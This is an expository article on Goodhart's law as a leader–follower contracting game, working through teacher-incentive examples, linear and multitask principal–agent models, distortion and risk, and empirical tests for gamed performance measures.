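# Goodhart's law in leader–follower games: how proxy-based incentives are modelled and where the models fail

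## Goodhart's law as a game between a leader and a follower

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people have a reason to raise it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who stated the idea in 1975. Economists and computer scientists have since built mathematical models of it. In these models, a principal cares about something she cannot reward directly, so she rewards a measure of it. An agent sees the reward rule and decides how to raise the measure.

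In a trial in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools chosen at random from a group of 100. The prizes were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary and went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam were given a very low score, which the charity hoped would discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, found that by the second year, scores under the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the others. About two-thirds of that gain came from getting more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam. The dropout rate did not change. Headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers neither came to school more often nor set more homework,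 and the estimated effect on a separate exam that carried no prizes was close to zero.

The pupils' learning is the true value, V, and the prize formula is the measure, M. Teaching is work, e, because it raises both. Coaching pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank is gaming, g, because it raises M but not V. The Kenyan estimates are so imprecise that Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out moderate gains in learning, and a similar trial in India found improvement on unfamiliar questions and in subjects outside the scheme. The mix of work and gaming in the response therefore varies from case to case.

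Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the definition of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical regularity will tend to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

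Neither sentence explains the collapse or says how much harm it does. At about the same time, the American economist Robert Lucas explained that a change of policy changes people's behaviour, so relationships from before the change are a poor guide to what comes after. Goodhart accepts this as the core of his own law and adds that the authorities also like to show that they have hit their targets, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The standard game includes Lucas's point but leaves out Goodhart's addition, because its principal wants V itself.

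### The order of play

A Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is a game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies payment for performance, uses games of this form. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out a model in which the principal, who leads, announces a payment rule and the agent, who follows, takes whichever action leaves him best off. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) points out that this differs from the textbook Stackelberg game because the leader observes only the outcome of the follower's action, never the action itself.

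Suppose the principal pays a fixed salary s plus b for each unit of the measure. The agent chooses e and g to maximise

s + b·M(e, g) − c(e, g),

where c is what the effort costs him. His choice is the best response to b. The principal reasons backwards. For each b she works out the best response, and then she picks the b whose response suits her best. Because she can adjust s to divide the proceeds, she does well to look for the largest surplus, V − c.

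For example, suppose a teacher can work up to two extra hours a week, and can spend the second hour on teaching or on drilling for the exam.

| The teacher's choice | Learning V | Score M | Cost c | Surplus V − c | His net reward at b = 0.5 | His net reward at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hour of teaching | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Two hours of teaching | 22 | 14 | 10 | 12 | −3 | 4 |
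| One hour of teaching, one of drilling | 12 | 16 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 7 |

At b = 1 the teacher's best response is to teach for an hour and drill for an hour, for a net gain of 7. At b = 0.5 he is indifferent between one hour of teaching and none. By the usual convention, the agent settles such ties in the principal's favour, so he teaches. The convention makes little difference, because at b = 0.51 he would strictly prefer to teach. Dütting and colleagues give the same justification.

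Surplus is the value of the learning minus the teacher's cost of producing it. One hour of teaching produces learning worth 12 at a cost of 4, and the salary determines how the principal and the teacher split the remaining 8. The first-best is the outcome the principal would choose if she could direct the teacher's hours: two hours of teaching, with a surplus of 12. She cannot reach it by paying for scores, because drilling costs the teacher less than a second hour of teaching and raises scores more. The second-best is one hour of teaching, with a surplus of 8, which she gets with any b from 0.5 to 0.625. A lower b gets her no teaching, and a higher one leads the teacher to drill.

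The principal could do better here by paying for a score of exactly 14 and nothing for 16. In optimal contracts, a better result can quite often earn less. Dütting and colleagues count this as a defect of such contracts, along with their reliance on exact knowledge of the agent's costs and the probabilities of each outcome, and this is one reason for studying simple rates such as b. If the principal may use any rule under which a higher score never earns less, the second-best is still 8.

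This analysis assumes that the leader commits to a rule and can't change it after the followers respond. Her advantage in a Stackelberg game comes from that commitment. If the district could look at the results in December and withhold prizes from schools that had obviously drilled, teachers who expected this would respond to the rule they thought the district would apply, regardless of what it had announced in February.

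### Naive and anticipating principals

A naive principal sets her rule as if it would not change the existing relation between M and V. In the example, she has only seen teachers teach, so she estimates about one and a half units of learning per point, sets b = 1 and expects two hours of teaching. She does not anticipate gaming, so scores are higher than she forecast and learning is much lower. Most popular accounts of Goodhart's law describe a principal like this.

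The principal in a Stackelberg game knows about drilling before she sets b, and she keeps b low because of it. Unlike in the popular story of Goodhart's law, at b = 0.5 nobody drills, scores track learning as well as they ever did, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. There is still a loss, because she gives up the second hour of teaching to avoid drilling. When effort can vary continuously, she usually tolerates some gaming as well, up to the point where a slightly stronger incentive would lose more through gaming than it gained in work. In either case, she has already accounted for the loss when she sets the rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), which studies rules for scoring people's reports, draws the same contrast with Goodhart and Lucas. Both warned of a shift in behaviour that spoils forecasts, whereas in the paper's setting the designer chooses the regime that produces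 the shift.

Goodhart himself has co-written a model of this kind. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated past data and then publishes it. The people it scores want high predictions and can inflate their data at a cost. If the statistician keeps the old formula, her predictions come out too high, by an amount the paper calls Goodhart bias. If she anticipates the inflation, she can calculate its size from the known costs. In the simplest case, she then subtracts a constant from everyone's prediction, and her forecasts are as accurate as before. But each person still gets a higher prediction by inflating, so everyone bears the cost of manipulation even though it no longer misleads the statistician.

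### Four failures under one name

People say "Goodhart's law" of at least four different outcomes, and a proof of one is often no proof of the next.

The mildest is that the relation between M and V changes. In the example, a point of score goes with 1.5 units of learning when the teacher only teaches for an hour, and with 0.75 when he also drills. This need not leave anyone worse off. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a clear case, though without an agent who reacts. Somebody keeps only the candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the goal and the measurement error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between goal and measure among the remaining candidates falls towards zero, but their average on the goal keeps rising without limit. They call this the benign form.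 The correlation fades because candidates above a very high threshold have nearly the same measured score, so there is little variation in the measure for the goal to correlate with.

A more serious failure is a shortfall from the first-best surplus. In the teacher's case, the surplus is 8 and the first-best is 12. A shortfall is also the easiest failure to prove, because a principal who sees only M could seldom reach the first-best anyway. The reward can still be a good idea despite a shortfall. In the teacher's case, the surplus would have been 0 without it.

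A principal should reconsider rewarding a measure when doing so is worse than leaving it alone. If drilling undid some of the teaching, so that the last row of the table yielded 8 units of learning instead of 12, the surplus at b = 1 would be −1, and the principal would do better to pay a flat salary. Whether rewarding the measure does this much harm can depend on the starting point, as an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Two goods, x and y, matter equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Someone who maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, which is a loss if he started with 3 of each good but a gain if he started with 2 of each. The outcome can also depend on the agent's ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent who maximises a proxy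 does worse than one who ignores it, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while an agent of suitably limited ability can still gain from following the proxy.

The last case is an unbounded loss. In Neth's example, the floor under y prevents it. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32 and the total would be near −5.7. Lowering the floor further would keep reducing the total, for almost no gain in x. Neth makes this point against Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model. Their theorem implies an arbitrarily large loss only if some neglected good can fall far enough, and often it cannot.

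The Kenyan prizes clearly changed the relation between the formula and learning. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning suffered, but surplus also subtracts the teachers' effort. If the true gain in learning was zero, the extra preparation sessions were a net loss, however small.

### Four mechanisms, one of which needs an agent

A different classification, widely used in writing on AI safety, sorts cases by cause rather than by damage. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

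- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less good than the general trend had promised, an example from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
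- Causal: the measure went along with the goal without causing it, so forcing the measure up does nothing. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of his own, brings about the collapse.

Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one requires an agent who responds to the principal. The other three can occur without such an agent, so a Stackelberg model has no particular advantage in explaining them. Within the adversarial variant, Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who exploit a measure on their own initiative from agents to whom the principal has given a reason to raise it. They call the second kind cobra effects, after the (possibly legendary) colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Kenya's prizes and the models of contract theory belong to this second kind. The categories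 overlap in practice because the agent usually causes harm through one of the other three mechanisms. For example, a teacher who drills students is using a cause of high scores that the principal did not account for.

### Two uses of a measure

The principal may use the measure to motivate the agent or to predict or select. A brand motivates when it pays a social-media influencer by the number of views or sales. Here V is something the agent produces, and the loss consists of effort that he misdirects or that she is afraid to induce. A bank predicts when it uses a credit score. V is then largely a fact about the agent that the principal wants to know, she need not pay him, and her loss is reduced accuracy. Dütting and colleagues treat both uses under one theory, since people who know how a classifier works will put effort into looking good to it. The difference still matters. If every borrower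 inflates his score by the same amount, the bank can subtract it. The more serious problem arises when some borrowers are better at inflating their scores than others.

Kenya's national leaving exam decides which secondary school, if any, will take a pupil, and the district exams used to award teachers' prizes are modelled closely on it. A pupil who has learned only how to guess well may therefore take a place that would otherwise have gone to another pupil.

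## The basic model: one measure, real work and gaming

The teacher in the earlier example had four packages of hours to choose from. Most economic models let the agent vary each kind of effort smoothly, because the principal's problem then takes only a few lines of calculus, and one can see how the answer changes as gaming gets easier. The smallest such model has one kind of work and one kind of gaming:

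- true value: V = e
- measure: M = e + γg
- the agent's cost: (e² + g²)/2
- his pay: s + bM

One unit of work adds 1 to the measure, and one unit of gaming adds γ (gamma). Gaming gets the agent nothing when γ = 0, while at γ = 1 an hour of drilling raises the score as much as an hour of teaching. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) uses the γ = 1 case to show how pay can attract useless effort. Because the cost function squares the amount of each activity, a small amount of either costs almost nothing, and each further unit costs more than the last.

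The agent adds work until the next unit costs him what it earns. That unit costs e and earns b, so he stops at e = b. The next unit of gaming costs g and earns γb, so g = γb. The salary s has no effect on either choice, since he gets it whatever he does. Putting both choices into the surplus gives

V − c = b − b²(1 + γ²)/2.

The surplus rises with b at first and then falls. It peaks where its slope, 1 − b(1 + γ²), reaches zero:

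b = 1/(1 + γ²), with a surplus of 1/(2(1 + γ²)).

The first-best is e = 1 and g = 0, with a surplus of 1/2. Rewarding the measure therefore gets her at most a share 1/(1 + γ²) of the first-best. With γ = 1, the numbers are:

| b | Work e | Gaming g | Measure M | True value V | Cost c | Surplus V − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
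| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | −0.3125 |

The true value, learning, rises with b throughout the table. But at b = 1.25 the principal would have done better to offer no reward at all, because the learning costs her more than it is worth. The agent won't take the job unless his pay covers his effort, including the effort he puts into gaming. At b = 1 he earns a bonus of 2 for effort that costs him 1, so the principal can cut his salary by 1 and still keep him. She then pays 1 in total for learning worth 1, and half of what she pays is for gaming.

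Surplus returns to zero at b = 2/(1 + γ²), which is always twice the best rate. When gaming is very effective, only a narrow range of rates is better than no reward. At γ = 3, the best b is 0.1, and anything above 0.2 is worse than no reward.

A naive principal assumes that M equals V, sets b = 1 and gets a surplus of (1 − γ²)/2. When γ is 0.5, her surplus is 0.375, compared with 0.4 for a principal who anticipates the gaming, so her mistake makes little difference. When γ is 2, her surplus is −1.5, compared with 0.1 for the principal who anticipates the gaming.

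In this model, the agent does γ units of gaming for each unit of work at every positive b, so a point of the measure always corresponds to 1/(1 + γ²) units of true value. Lowering b therefore doesn't make the measure a more accurate guide to true value. It helps because the value of the work grows in proportion to b, while the cost of the effort grows in proportion to b². For the same reason, a small enough reward is always better than none, as long as gaming only wastes the agent's time.

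### Gaming that does damage

Often it does worse than that. Gibbons repeats three cases from a 1994 article he wrote with the economists George Baker and Kevin Murphy. Division managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at some cost to the firm. Salespeople at Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, earned commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits for millions of dollars alleging that the salespeople had overstated customers' past usage. Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to profits from the repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, after California officials had prepared to close its repair business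 across the state.

To include such damage, let each unit of gaming destroy h units of true value, so that V = e − hg. The agent doesn't bear the damage, so he still chooses e = b and g = γb. The surplus becomes

b(1 − hγ) − b²(1 + γ²)/2,

and the best b is (1 − hγ)/(1 + γ²), provided this is positive. With γ = 1 and h = 0.5, the best b falls to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.0625, an eighth of the first-best.

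Once hγ reaches 1, no positive reward helps, because each extra unit of b brings one unit of work and γ units of gaming, and the gaming destroys at least as much value as the work creates. Above 1, the formula gives a negative b, which rewards low scores, but an agent whose effort cannot fall below zero would respond by doing nothing. The principal's best offer is then a flat salary. Since h and γ multiply, mild damage is enough to reach this point when gaming is very effective. With γ = 5, h need only be 0.2.

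Gibbons also mentions a firm that installs car windshields, where the economist Edward Lazear found that output rose after a switch from salaries to pay per windshield. In the model's terms, γ was close to zero there. Gibbons regards the firm as an exception, because few jobs are so narrowly defined or so easy to monitor.

### Many tasks and the angle between them

Most jobs have more than two parts. Suppose the agent divides his effort among n tasks, a₁ to aₙ, and the cost is half the sum of their squares. Let f₁ be the true value of a unit of the first task and q₁ its effect on the measure, and so on for the others. Then

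V = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, or f·a for short, and M = q₁a₁ + … + qₙaₙ, or q·a.

Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit this version to the accounting scholars Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, who published it in 1994. For each task, the agent again works until the next unit costs what it earns, so he chooses a = bq. The surplus is b(f·q) − b²|q|²/2, where |q|² is the sum of the squared q's, and it peaks at

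b = f·q/|q|².

The principal would have chosen a = f, for a first-best surplus of |f|²/2. At the best b she gets (f·q)²/(2|q|²). Dividing the second by the first leaves

(f·q)²/(|f|²|q|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and q, if one draws both as arrows from the same point.

For any efforts a, the surplus is the first-best minus half the squared distance between a and f. By paying on the measure, the principal can move the agent only along the line through the origin and q, and b sets how far he goes. She therefore chooses b to bring him to the point on that line nearest to f. How much she loses depends on the angle between the line and f. At 30 degrees she gets three-quarters of the first-best, at 45 degrees half, and at 60 degrees a quarter. At 90 degrees the nearest point is zero, so the measure is useless to her.

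This angle is the usual measure of distortion. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, proposed describing any performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the squared cosine of the angle is the share of surplus that remains despite the distortion.

Suppose a teacher can explain new material, correct homework or drill for the exam. A unit of each is worth f = (2, 2, 0) and raises scores by q = (2, 1, 2). Then f·q is 6 and |q|² is 9, so the best b is 2/3. The teacher puts 4/3 into explaining, 2/3 into homework and 4/3 into drilling, which produces a surplus of 2. The first-best surplus is 4, with 2 put into explaining, 2 into homework and nothing into drilling. The teacher therefore drills although it has no value, and puts half as much into homework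 as into explaining although they matter equally.

The cosine does not show whether a measure rewards gaming or leaves out real work. Gibbons gives two cases in which the angle is 45 degrees. In the first, only the first task matters but both count towards the measure. In the second, both tasks matter but only the first counts. The principal gets half the first-best in both cases, but the best b is 1/2 in the first, because a higher b would encourage too much gaming, and 1 in the second, where there is no gaming.

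The best b can also be small because of the measure's scale. Gibbons writes the formula as (|f|/|q|)cos θ, which separates scale from alignment. If the district marks the exam out of 1,000 instead of 100, every q is ten times larger and the best b is a tenth of what it was, while the efforts and the surplus stay the same. We therefore can't infer distortion from a low rate per point without knowing how easily the agent can produce a point.

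Because the share depends only on the angle, we can calculate how much a better measure is worth. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that a principal might pay to replace a measure with one at a smaller angle. If the first-best surplus is 1/2, reducing the angle from 45 to 30 degrees raises the surplus from 0.25 to 0.375, so she would pay up to 0.125 for the better exam.

When gaming is harmful, the squared cosine understates the principal's share of the attainable first-best. The harm makes an entry of f negative, so the first-best used in the cosine includes a negative amount of gaming, as if the agent could repair damage that nobody had done. In the case above with γ = 1 and h = 0.5, the squared cosine is 0.1, but the principal gets 0.125 of what is attainable.

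### Noise and the agent's dislike of risk

Before economists studied distortion, they usually explained weak incentives by risk. An agent's results depend partly on chance, so a stronger reward makes his income vary more. If he dislikes this variation, the principal has to pay him extra to accept it.

Suppose chance adds an error with variance σ² to the measure, and let r stand for the agent's aversion to risk. Under the usual assumptions (a bell-shaped error and an aversion that doesn't change with his income), bearing the risk is as bad for him as losing rb²σ²/2 for certain. The error is the same whatever he does, so his efforts are still a = bq. Only the surplus changes, and the best reward becomes

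b = f·q/(|q|² + rσ²).

Budde writes the resulting surplus as the product of three factors: the first-best surplus, the squared cosine, and |q|²/(|q|² + rσ²). The last factor is the share that remains after the loss from risk. With γ = 1 and rσ² = 2, distortion halves the first-best surplus of 0.5 and risk halves it again, leaving 0.125.

Distortion and risk can lead to the same pay scheme, so someone who sees only the scheme cannot tell which problem the principal has. If the measure is open to gaming with γ = 1 and the agent is risk-neutral, the best b is 1/2 and the surplus is 0.25. If nobody can game the measure but rσ² = 1, the best b and the surplus are the same. In the first case 0.125 is lost to gaming, and in the second the same amount goes to compensating the agent for risk.

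Noise and distortion need different remedies, however. If the district averages two exams with independent errors, it halves σ². In the noisy case, this raises the best b to 2/3 and the surplus to 1/3. It changes nothing in the distorted case, because two exams that reward drilling equally are as distorted as one. The principal may also have to choose between a noisy measure and a distorted one. A perfectly precise measure with γ = 2 gets her a fifth of the first-best surplus, while the noisy but undistorted measure gets her half. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, note that Baker used this trade-off to explain why pay depends little on some very precise measures.

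Risk also changes how the best b depends on the measure's scale. Without risk, the best b always falls as the measure responds more strongly to effort. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that when there is risk, the best b rises with |q| until |q|² equals rσ², then falls. It starts low because, when the measure barely responds to effort, a high b would add a lot of risk and induce very little work.

Without distortion, risk can only make incentives too weak. A risk-neutral agent should then get b = 1, which amounts to renting him the job and letting him keep the proceeds, and he reaches the first-best. With distortion, the reward can be too strong even for a risk-neutral agent. Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), reports that empirical tests of the older, risk-based account have had little success in finding weaker incentives where risk is higher, and sometimes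 find the reverse. He suggests that in uncertain settings firms often don't know which tasks to assign, so they leave the choice to the worker and pay for results.

### An agent who sees the circumstances first

So far the effects of each task have been fixed. In Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), they vary with circumstances that the agent learns after signing the contract but before acting. The principal never learns them. A teacher, for instance, finds out during the year which pupils are close to a pass mark and which topics the examiners often repeat.

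There is only one kind of effort, e, with cost e²/2. A unit of it adds v to the true value and m to the measure, and both numbers depend on the circumstances. The agent looks at m and chooses e = bm. He has no reason to look at v. Averaging over all circumstances, with E for the average, the expected surplus is bE[vm] − b²E[m²]/2, and the best b is

b = E[vm]/E[m²].

This is the many-task formula again, with each set of circumstances in the place of a task and weighted by its probability. The share of the first-best is again a squared cosine. If one scales v and m so that both average 1, the formula becomes

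b = (1 + cov(v, m))/(1 + var(m)),

where cov(v, m) measures how far v and m rise and fall together from one set of circumstances to another. Noise that the agent cannot influence appears nowhere in it.

Autor's *Lecture Note* (2003), written for a graduate course at MIT, works through Baker's example with two equally likely situations. In one, v is 10 and m is 5, and in the other, v is 5 and m is 10. The measure responds more to effort when effort is worth less, so v and m have a correlation of −1. A reward still helps, because effort is worth something in both situations and the reward gets the agent to make some. E[vm] is 50 and E[m²] is 62.5, so the best b is 0.8. The agent then puts in 4 where he should put in 10, and 8 where he should put in 5, and the principal gets a surplus of 20 out of a possible 31.25.

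His knowledge lowers the surplus here because it leads him to shift effort to the wrong situation. If he had to choose his effort before he knew which situation he was in, v and m would both be 7.5 on average, the best b would be 1, and the surplus would be about 28.1. If the measure had followed the true value, the same knowledge would have raised the surplus to 31.25.

The example also shows that b affects both how much effort the agent makes and when he makes it, so a principal with only this one rate has to compromise between the two. Autor explains that a principal who could also observe effort would set two rates, one for the score that the agent's effort would produce on average and another for the actual score minus that average. In this example the first rate would be 1 and the second −1. The agent would then put in 10 where effort is worth 10 and 5 where it is worth 5, which is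 the first-best.

### Why a good record is a poor guide

In these models, a measure's past correlation with the goal can be almost useless for predicting how well it will work as an incentive, though people often choose measures on that basis. Suppose V is work plus luck, and M is gaming plus the same luck. Before anyone rewards M, work and gaming are constant, so only luck moves V and M, and they are perfectly correlated. Rewarding M then increases gaming but not work. If M is instead work plus a large error of its own, the correlation is close to zero, but a risk-neutral agent will reach the first-best at b = 1.

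Gibbons, crediting Baker, gives a realistic example. The business cycle moves a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price together, so the two may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long run, and the principal could not have predicted this from the earlier correlation. The principal needs to know whether the actions that raise M most for the agent also raise V most. Past data contain this information only if agents had reason to vary those actions while someone was recording both M and V.

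Baker also used the argument to explain why a school system might give standardised tests but keep the scores out of teachers' pay. In his account, the scores are informative because nobody earns anything by raising them. Kaarbøe and Olsen object that a teacher may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can persuade the administration that he is talented and lead to a higher salary later, or decide which class he gets. Setting b to zero therefore may not remove the agent's incentive to raise the measure.

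A more useful test compares the association between the measure and the goal before and after the reward is introduced. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, show that a measure is distorted if this association weakens when the measure starts to count for more. They applied the test to agencies that ran a US government job-training programme and found weak support for distortion. The association also weakens in the two-effort model, where an extra point goes with one unit of learning when differences in scores come only from teaching, but with 1/(1 + γ²) units once teachers are drilling for a reward.

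Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, applied the test to Economic Value Added, a trademarked version of profit minus a charge for the capital a firm uses. Many American companies adopted it for their executives' bonuses in the mid-1990s. Sloof and van Praag matched these companies with similar firms that did not adopt it, using one comparison group to allow for economic conditions and another to allow for selection. Selection matters because a firm may adopt a measure just when it is tracking the share price unusually well, and the relation would then weaken by itself. Using a version of the measure that they calculated from the firms' accounts, they found that it was distorted and that executives gamed it.

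They add that it may still be better than the alternatives, and the two-effort model supports this. At γ = 1 and b = 0.5, a point represents half as much learning as before, but surplus has risen from 0 to 0.25.

### What depends on the assumptions

Restricting the reward to be linear does not hurt the principal in the two-effort model without noise. Whatever score the agent chooses, he reaches it at the lowest effort cost, using γ units of gaming for each unit of work. A prize for hitting a target would change the score he aims for but not this mix. In the earlier example, paying for a score of exactly 14 worked only because none of the teacher's packages that included drilling came to 14.

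When the measure is noisy and the agent is risk-averse, linear pay is no longer the best rule in general. According to Gibbons, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a steep penalty below a very low threshold can come close to the first-best, since the agent works hard to avoid it and almost never suffers it. But if the agent acts day by day and watches his total, he stops working once he passes the threshold. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a day-by-day model in 1987 to justify linear pay, and Gibbons thinks the model is mainly valuable for drawing attention to this kind of gaming. Autor gives the example of two rival computer makers, Tandem and Stratus, which each had a large jump in sales at the end of their own financial year. Those years ended in different quarters, so the business cycle is an unlikely cause. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) justify linear pay differently in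 *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*. Their agent can gamble with his results at no cost, and he gains from doing so under any rule that pays more for a spread of outcomes than for their average. Linear pay is the most profitable rule for the principal if the agent doesn't mind risk and cannot be fined.

The assumption of quadratic costs matters more. It keeps the mix of work and gaming constant, so a weaker reward never raises the share of real work in the measure. Suppose the teacher has qualms about gaming, which add 0.6 to the cost of each unit. With γ = 1, he does no gaming until b exceeds 0.6. The principal's best choice is then b = 0.6, which gives a surplus of 0.42 with no gaming. The formula for purely quadratic costs would set b at 0.5 and predict a surplus of 0.25.

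The cosine is also valid only if every task is equally costly to the agent. If gaming costs four times as much as work at each level of effort, the agent does a quarter as much of it. With γ = 1, the principal then gets 80 percent of the first-best, although the angle between f and q is still 45 degrees. Budde's remedy is to compare the agent's efforts with those the principal would have chosen, after weighting each by its cost. This also works when doing more of one task changes the cost of another. If the agent is risk-neutral, a measure that follows the true value exactly still achieves the first-best. If the agent is risk-averse, *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) finds that the best measure puts extra weight on the tasks the agent finds easy. The agent responds more readily to incentives on those tasks, so the principal can get the same work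 with a lower b, which exposes the agent to less risk.

Finally, the model assumes the principal pays for all of the agent's effort through a salary, s, that she can lower as his bonus rises. This can require a negative salary, and a school district can't usually charge teachers for their jobs. If s cannot go below zero, the principal keeps V − bM, and her best bonus rate is half the earlier one. With γ = 1, she sets b = 0.25 and keeps 0.125, and the teacher is better off by 0.0625. She would keep nothing at b = 0.5, the rate that maximises the surplus.

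A principal who pays nothing for the reward, such as a place in a published ranking, is instead tempted to keep strengthening it. If she cares only about V and ignores the agent's effort, she sees every increase in b as an improvement as long as hγ is below 1, however much of his time goes into gaming. When hγ is above 1, gaming destroys more value than work creates, and even the weakest reward makes her worse off.

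## Substitution: how pay for one task draws effort from another

In the basic model, how hard an activity is for the agent depends only on how much of it he does, so a teacher who drills more does not explain less as a result. Opponents of test-based pay usually worry that a teacher who earns a bonus for basic skills may take the time from reasoning, speaking and writing, which the exam doesn't cover. The basic model leaves out this effect. Teaching basic skills is real work, so the teacher need not be gaming anything, but he gives up other work to do it.

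Holmström and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which introduces it with the dispute over teachers' pay. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus.

Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which the exam measures, and t₂ his effort on reasoning, which nobody measures. An extra unit of basics adds B₁ to the true value, and an extra unit of reasoning adds B₂. His cost is C(t₁, t₂), and subscripts denote its partial derivatives. C₁ is the cost of one more unit of basics, C₁₁ is how fast C₁ rises as he does more basics, and C₁₂ is how fast C₁ rises as he does more reasoning. C₂ and C₂₂ are defined the same way for reasoning.

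If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are cost substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other harder, typically because both use up the same hours or energy. If C₁₂ is negative, they are cost complements. For example, a teacher who has just prepared a lesson on fractions can add a puzzle about fractions with little extra work. The basic model set C₁₂ to zero.

C₁₂ describes the teacher's costs, not how pupils learn. Teaching basic skills may help pupils to reason, even though it leaves the teacher less time to teach reasoning. Holmström and Milgrom point out that only the interaction in costs enters their formula directly. An interaction in pupils' learning matters only by changing B₁ and B₂.

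### Rewarding one task when nobody can measure the other

The teacher earns b for each unit of basics and nothing for reasoning. He adds basics until their marginal cost, C₁, equals b, and he adds reasoning until its marginal cost, C₂, equals zero. He still does some reasoning because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for no extra pay and dislike only the work beyond that. This assumption changes nothing in a model with one task, but it is essential here because the bonus can draw effort away from reasoning only if the teacher would do some reasoning unpaid.

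Now the principal raises b a little, and the teacher does more basics. If the tasks are substitutes, reasoning becomes dearer, and he cuts it back until C₂ is zero again. That takes a cut of C₁₂/C₂₂ units of reasoning for each unit of basics he adds. The principal therefore gains B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the extra unit, and its cost to the teacher is b. If he is also averse to risk, she has to weigh the risk that a higher b puts on him. The best rate is

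b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² the variance of the error in the measure, as before.

The sign of C₁₂ matters only in the numerator. The denominator contains its square, so an interaction of either sign makes the bracketed term smaller. That term is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort on basics rises once the teacher has adjusted his effort on reasoning in response. The smaller it is, the more strongly he responds to the bonus, and the more effort the principal gets for the same amount of risk.

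For an example with numbers, suppose that a teacher does one unit of each task unpaid, and that any other mix costs him

((t₁ − 1)² + (t₂ − 1)²)/2 + ρ(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1).

Here ρ (rho) is C₁₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Solving his two conditions gives t₁ = 1 + b/(1 − ρ²) and t₂ = 1 − ρb/(1 − ρ²). Without risk, the best rate is B₁ − ρB₂.

| Case | Best b | Basics t₁ | Reasoning t₂ | Surplus with no reward | Surplus at best b | First-best surplus |
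|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: ρ = 0, B₁ = B₂ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Substitutes: ρ = 0.5, B₁ = B₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Complements: ρ = −0.5, B₁ = B₂ = 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
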